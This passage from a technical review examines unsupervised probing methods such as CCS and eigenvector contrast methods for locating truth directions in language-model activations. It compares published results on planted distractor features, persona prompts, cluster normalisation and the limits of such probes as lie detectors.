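The tie probably affects Schouten and Bloem's own datasets. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) counts 1,496 statements in cities and 354 in sp_en_trans. Even if every statement formed its own pair, both datasets would be below the 2,049 pairs at which the full tie ends. Yet RRC reached 99% and 98% on them at the answer token. A direction picked arbitrarily from the tied ones would give arbitrary answers on the training pairs and would be unlikely to do so well on new questions. The code behind these results therefore probably broke the tie in a way that the RRC formula doesn't specify. The code that Schouten and colleagues released with their earlier paper doesn't settle this, because CCR, the method they proposed there, doesn't divide by S.

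One standard remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S:

(S − K)w = λ(S + ρI)w.

For a unit vector w in the tied subspace, wᵀ(S − K)w is 2wᵀSw, so the score becomes 2wᵀSw / (wᵀSw + ρ). This is highest where the activations vary most, so adding ρI to S brings back some of the dependence on scale that RRC was meant to avoid. As ρ grows, the method approaches CRC-TPC. If ρI is instead added to S in the equivalent equation −Kw = (λ − 1)Sw, the method approaches DRC. The two equations have the same solutions without ρ but different ones with it, so a description of RRC should specify both the equation and the value of ρ.

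Truncation, the remedy that Wu and colleagues use for PCA++, also requires choosing how many components to keep. In their simulations, keeping a fixed share of the dimensions (10, 20 or 40%) instead of two components reintroduced noise. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* proposes methods for choosing this number when there are very few samples.

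CCS can overfit its training pairs in a similar way. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2. A probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.4 would have done better, with a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2. The trained probes often gave both members of a test pair a high probability, or both a low one. Accuracy stayed high because the correct member usually still had the higher probability.

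### Truth, polarity and the unnegated claim

An ordered list of eigenvectors is an advantage when a dataset varies several features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem tested this on cities by writing four statements about each city, which affirm or deny that it lies in the correct or an incorrect country. For Paris, the features are:

| Statement | Truth τ | Truth of the unnegated claim b | Polarity p |
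|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Each feature adds up to zero over the four statements. The sum of the four activations should therefore vary little along a direction that encodes any of them, and one can apply DRC to this sum. Alternatively, one can apply it to the six pairwise differences. If z₁ to z₄ are the scores of the four statements, then

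(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)² − Σzᵢ² = 2Σzᵢzⱼ
Σ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² − 3Σzᵢ² = −2Σzᵢzⱼ,

where sums over i and j run over the six pairs. The right-hand sides differ only in sign, so the two versions have the same eigenvectors in reverse order, just as they do for ordinary contrast pairs.

On held-out statements, the top eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third by polarity. Four points have only three independent differences, so this design could reveal at most three features. The formula treats the four statements alike, and applying it doesn't require knowing which country is correct, although naming the eigenvectors afterwards does.

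This agrees well with the results of Bürger and colleagues, who used labels and other models. They describe the activation of a statement as

μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the mean for the statement's dataset, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P a "polarity-sensitive" one, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In the table, τp always equals b. So t_P encodes the truth of the unnegated claim, which is what DRC's second eigenvector separates.

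Bürger and colleagues report two dimensions and Schouten and Bloem report three, but the results don't conflict. Bürger and colleagues removed polarity by putting affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets and subtracting each dataset's mean. They then averaged the true and the false statements in each dataset and computed principal components of the averages. On Llama 3 8B, the first two components explained more than 60% of the variance and pointed almost exactly along t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. They explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. When Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector, they added a polarity direction.

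Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are always perpendicular, even when they separate features whose directions aren't. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the model represents the three features at right angles.

The formula of Bürger and colleagues also shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of pairs. If both members of a pair are affirmative and differ only in the country, their difference lies along t_G + t_P. An eigenvector method would find this combined direction with a clearly dominant eigenvalue, which would not reveal that the direction can fail on negated statements. On those statements, truth moves the activations along t_G − t_P, so if t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, true and false statements get the same score along t_G + t_P. Bürger and colleagues observed this kind of failure when a direction trained on affirmative statements did not separate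 true negated statements from false ones.

Pairs that differ by the word "not" avoid this problem. The unnegated claim is the same in both members, so t_P cancels. Centring removes polarity, which leaves only t_G. Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on such pairs, but it was still less accurate and less stable than logistic regression, which uses labels. On topics outside the training data, CCS reached 84.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 20 random training samples, while logistic regression reached 94.6% with a standard deviation of 0.7. Bürger and colleagues did not test eigenvector methods.

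They also caution that truth may take up more than two dimensions. After they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe trained on labels could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some features evidently track truth only within a single topic. Because Schouten and Bloem used only statements about cities, their truth eigenvector may partly consist of such features.

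### Many directions that predict truth

Roger approached the same question by counting the separate directions CCS could find. This meant training a CCS probe, then another at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. When the CCS probes were trained on all datasets together, their average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered average accuracy from 92% to 91%.

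Another of Roger's experiments removed a single direction, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. This reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%, so truth may not have the 20 or more dimensions that the previous result could suggest.

A two-dimensional example shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose truth moves activations by s(1, 1), where s is +1 or −1, and nothing else differs between partners. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each classifies every pair correctly because the truth direction has a component along each. Removing (1, 0) leaves a perfect classifier along (0, 1), but removing (1, 1) leaves no difference between partners. The covariance matrix of the pair differences has only one non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the truth direction, (1, 1).

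Twenty accurate perpendicular probes are therefore compatible with a single truth eigenvector. In the component table, accuracy on cities is concentrated in one component. PC2 reaches 97% at the period token, and no other component exceeds 59%. But the results come from different models, so they don't show that Roger's 20 directions would reduce to one.

A CCS co-author replied that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that probes which sort statements into the same two groups are equivalent for their purposes. On questions with known answers, probes that are over 90% accurate must agree most of the time. On questions that people can't check, the probes might disagree, and then it would matter which one the method returned.

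Roger also measured the accuracy of random, untrained directions. On some easy datasets they averaged about 75%, once labels had determined the sign. On such a dataset, 70% accuracy would be no evidence that an eigenvector encodes truth. The evidence for COPA's second eigenvector is stronger, since the other four of the first five principal components score only 50 to 60% at the same token. But Schouten and Bloem don't report the accuracy of random directions on COPA, which would be a better baseline than 50%.

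## Prompts with a planted competing feature

The competing feature in COPA was accidental, and Schouten and Bloem had to infer from examples that it was sentiment. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues planted competing features in prompts. They knew which prompt contained which feature, so they could measure how often a probe followed the planted feature instead of the right answer. They also proved that a probe can follow any feature of the question and still have a perfect CCS loss.

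### A perfect probe for any feature of the question

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the right answer or the result of a coin toss. The first theorem is that the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its predictions are exactly h. The proof inserts the probe into the formulas:

- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
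- confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero
- prediction: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The main example uses film reviews. One member of each contrast pair labels the review "positive" and the other labels it "negative". After the label, Farquhar and colleagues add the word "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so both members of a pair end in the same word. If h is 1 for "Banana", the probe gives these probabilities:

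| Last word | Text labelled "positive" | Text labelled "negative" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | negative |

Each row sums to one and contains a zero, so the loss is zero, but the accuracy is 50%. This probe detects the combination of word and label, not "Banana" alone. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Banana" would give both members of a pair the same probability, making the consistency term 1.

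The second theorem applies to any trained probe and any desired set of answers. Replacing both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the desired one produces a new probe that gives the desired answers at the same loss. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for "Cats are mammals: Yes" and "No" become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". Under the original CCS loss, however, this change would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term is small only when at least one probability is near zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore introduced the symmetric confidence term that Schouten and Bloem later used. With this term, both versions have a loss of 0.02.

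These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. With few enough training pairs, a linear probe can produce any balanced set of answers on those pairs, as the calculation for RRC showed. With more pairs, a linear probe can represent the probes in the theorems only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of word and label.

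### Why centring leaves the combination in place

Suppose the activations do contain such a direction. The simplified model of a contrast pair then has two more terms:

xᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + a(positive) + sᵢt + hᵢb + hᵢu
xᵢ⁻ = cᵢ + a(negative) − sᵢt + hᵢb − hᵢu

hᵢ is now +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", b is the direction for the word, and u is the direction for the combination of word and label. Since each word follows half of the reviews, hᵢ averages zero among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" texts. Centring therefore removes the effect of the label, a(positive) or a(negative), but leaves the term along u unchanged. The difference between partners is 2sᵢt + 2hᵢu.

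Laurito and colleagues explain the planted-word result with a similar decomposition. They assume that the model represents the combination of two features as a separate direction, and cite Marks's observations of such directions.

Truth has the same structure in this dataset. A text labelled "positive" is true if the review is positive, so truth is a combination of the review's sentiment and the label. A stronger method that removed the label and every combination involving it would therefore remove truth too.

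The three eigenvector objectives can be calculated directly. Assume that t, b and u are at right angles, that word and sentiment are unrelated, and that the three directions have lengths 1, 3 and 1.5:

| Direction | Scores of the two partners | CRC-TPC: S − K | DRC: −K | RRC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, t | s and −s | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Word alone, b | 3h and 3h | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| Word and label, u | 1.5h and −1.5h | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |

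All three methods reject the word itself, despite its large variance. CRC-TPC and DRC select u over truth because u is longer, while RRC scores the two equally, as it did with the perfect distractor in the four-axis example. If u had length 0.5 instead, CRC-TPC and DRC would select truth.

RRC, which ignores length, could still fail in that case. The truth scores are likely to be noisier than the scores for the planted word, because many reviews are mixed while the word is unambiguous, and a little noise is enough to break the tie in favour of the word. This is a prediction from the formulas; Schouten and Bloem did not test DRC or RRC on planted features.

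The second theorem also has a counterpart for the eigenvector methods. Their objectives depend only on the averages of A², B² and AB, where A and B are the scores of the two statements in a pair. Reversing the signs of both scores in a pair changes none of these products, so any set of such reversals leaves all three objectives unchanged as long as the scores still average zero.

### Random words and opinions

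Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used IMDb film reviews, BoolQ and the topic-classification dataset DBpedia. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss. The comparison included CRC-TPC, which they call PCA, and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. Logistic regression on labels served as the upper limit and worked well throughout, though its accuracy was measured on the data it was trained on.

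On IMDb with Chinchilla, the random words reduced the accuracy of CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the last word with high accuracy. The CCS seeds split into two groups, and many predicted the word with 100% accuracy. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would be unlikely to help, because a probe that predicts the word perfectly can have almost no loss.

The results differed on other datasets and models. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, the top principal component separated right from wrong answers and the second separated the two random words. CRC-TPC therefore did well, while CCS found the right answer from some starting points and the random word from others. T5-11B resembled Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, but on DBpedia all the unlabelled methods were close to chance, although logistic regression solved the task. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though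 its CCS results were again split by starting point.

Real prompts are unlikely to end with "Banana" or "Shed", so the next experiment planted an opinion instead. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gives her view of the review, which is chosen at random. On Chinchilla, CCS and CRC-TPC both predicted Alice's view well but the review's sentiment badly, and CCS no longer split into two groups. A single mention of Alice's view was enough to produce a clear result on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but a similarly clear result on T5-FLAN-XXL took several repetitions.

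These probes may not have found anything like a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature could be whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the label at the end of the prompt. In the simplified model, hᵢ would stand for Alice's view, and u for its agreement with the label.

The prompts in the third experiment did not state Alice's view of the final question. In their worked examples, Alice identifies topics correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on the others. CRC-TPC and k-means kept high accuracy on both. But a plot of the top three components showed groups for company and non-company texts, so CRC-TPC may have succeeded only because the right answer happened to vary more.

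Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the CCS failure on three smaller models. With Mistral 7B, no CCS probe followed Alice's view of companies, and CRC-TPC scored 100% on both groups of texts. The model's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when Alice's examples were biased. CRC-TPC thus recovered the right answer where the model usually gave a wrong one, as Burns and colleagues wanted such a method to do. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the smaller models represent Alice's opinion less prominently than Chinchilla does.

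Like CCS, the closed-form method failed on the reviews with random words and stated opinions, but it avoided some seed-dependent failures on DBpedia. Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often the two methods gave the same answer. For comparison, two methods with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

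### Prompts that invoke a persona

Prompt wording can change which direction a probe finds, even without a planted feature. Using Chinchilla and TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain question with two longer prompts. One introduces a Professor Smith and gives his instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, while the other gives only the instructions. Both longer prompts led to higher accuracy than the plain question, especially for k-means and CRC-TPC, so CRC-TPC, the eigenvector method, was more sensitive to the wording than CCS. Results on the two T5 models were less systematic.

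Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. Results from Laurito and colleagues with Mistral 7B count against the reply that the instructions create more knowledge to find by making the model work out the answer more carefully. They used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. Logistic regression reached 81% with all three prompts, but CRC-TPC rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either set of instructions. The information was about equally available to a labelled probe with each prompt, but its prominence among the pair differences changed.

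### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose a repair called cluster normalisation, which changes the activations before CCS or CRC-TPC uses them:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
3. Within each cluster, centre the first members on their own mean and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the second members.
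4. Train CCS, or compute the top principal component, on the normalised pairs from all clusters together.

They normalise the test data in the ordinary way, without clusters, because the direction should also work on new data that doesn't fit the old clusters.

The simplified model shows why this can work. In the average of a pair, sᵢt and hᵢu cancel but hᵢb remains, so the clusters can separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, hᵢ is always +1, so the hᵢu term adds u to every first member and −u to every second member, and centring removes it. The truth term, sᵢt, remains as long as each cluster has a balance of right answers.

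The table gives accuracies on Mistral 7B in per cent. The first two rows use IMDb, and the rest use CommonClaim:

| Prompt | Logistic regression | CRC-TPC | CRC-TPC, clustered | CCS | CCS, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 94 | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 85 | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 |
| Plain question | 81 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Literal instructions | 81 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
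| Professor Smith | 81 | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

With random words, normalisation adds 30 points for CRC-TPC and 24 for CCS, which leaves them 13 and 17 points below logistic regression. Clustering also usually helped on the other five models Laurito and colleagues tested.

When prompts include Alice's stated opinion, clustering raises CCS's accuracy by 21 points but CRC-TPC's by only one. Her opinion interfered with CRC-TPC less to begin with, yet CRC-TPC still trails logistic regression by 16 points after clustering. Some other property may account for much of the remaining variance. Clustering made CCS less accurate on Phi-2 in this test, so it isn't reliable on every model.

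Cluster normalisation does not reduce the differences between the plain, literal and professor prompts. Every prompt within a set has the same instructions, so the clustering has no groups to separate. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

A second limitation is that centring does not remove features that combine the planted word with truth. Suppose the model has a direction v along which partners differ by 2sᵢhᵢv. Scores along v match truth for "Banana" reviews and reverse it for "Shed" reviews, so overall accuracy is 50%. The feature remains after centring because hᵢ is constant within each cluster but sᵢ still varies. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method keeps such combinations.

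The clusters could also remove the truth signal. Both members of an IMDb pair contain the whole review, so the pair average can carry its sentiment. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, sᵢ would be constant within each cluster, and centring would erase the truth signal just as it erases the planted word. The gains with random words suggest that this wasn't a major problem on IMDb. But the method assumes that the pair average doesn't reveal the answer, and Laurito and colleagues say this assumption needs further study.

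### Coherent probabilities for something other than truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS could fail without a planted feature. They used LLaMA 30b and pairs of plain statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation. On three late layers, probes with one hidden layer of 100 neurons reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.2 from the best constant guess, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%.

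On two of the layers, the probes had mostly learned to recognise negation. They gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, although the researchers had centred and rescaled the two groups separately. A linear probe could hardly do this on centred data, because its average score is the same for both groups. The same is true of the eigenvector methods, so they probably wouldn't fail in this way.

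However, linear CCS probes did no better. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that their accuracies were 53 to 56% and their losses 0.002 to 0.004. The probes must have found some other direction on which the two members of each pair consistently had opposite values, and an eigenvector method might select such a direction too.

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a logical argument. For a statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

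Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore give perfectly consistent probabilities. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some alternatives to truth, but far from all. These alternatives are harder to detect than a random word. On a test set of well-known facts, "true" and "true and commonly believed" give almost the same answers, so high accuracy wouldn't show which one the probe had found. Levinstein and Herrmann believe most of their conceptual objections also apply, with some changes, to methods based on principal components and clustering.

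### When another feature is useful

Schouten and Bloem think the ability to find features other than truth can also be an advantage. They want to find all the competing directions, whereas Laurito and colleagues try to remove them. Farquhar and colleagues' plots of the planted-word data partly support Schouten and Bloem's approach. Review sentiment was still visible in the top three components, so a researcher with a few labels might have recovered it. Farquhar and colleagues reject contrast pairs as a way to discover knowledge, but they agree that the pairs may be useful for interpreting models.

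This defence depends on well-built pairs, and researchers can't check that by reading a single pair. The two texts of a "Banana" pair differ only in the label, as the method requires, but the last word varies from one pair to the next, which creates the competing feature. Researchers therefore need to control what varies across the whole dataset as well as within each pair. Ending every prompt in the same word would remove this competing feature, but researchers can only make such fixes for features they have thought to look for.

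Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like knowledge, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Although a few labelled questions can distinguish sentiment from truth on COPA, they can't distinguish the model's knowledge from the beliefs of a simulated expert who gets the same questions right.
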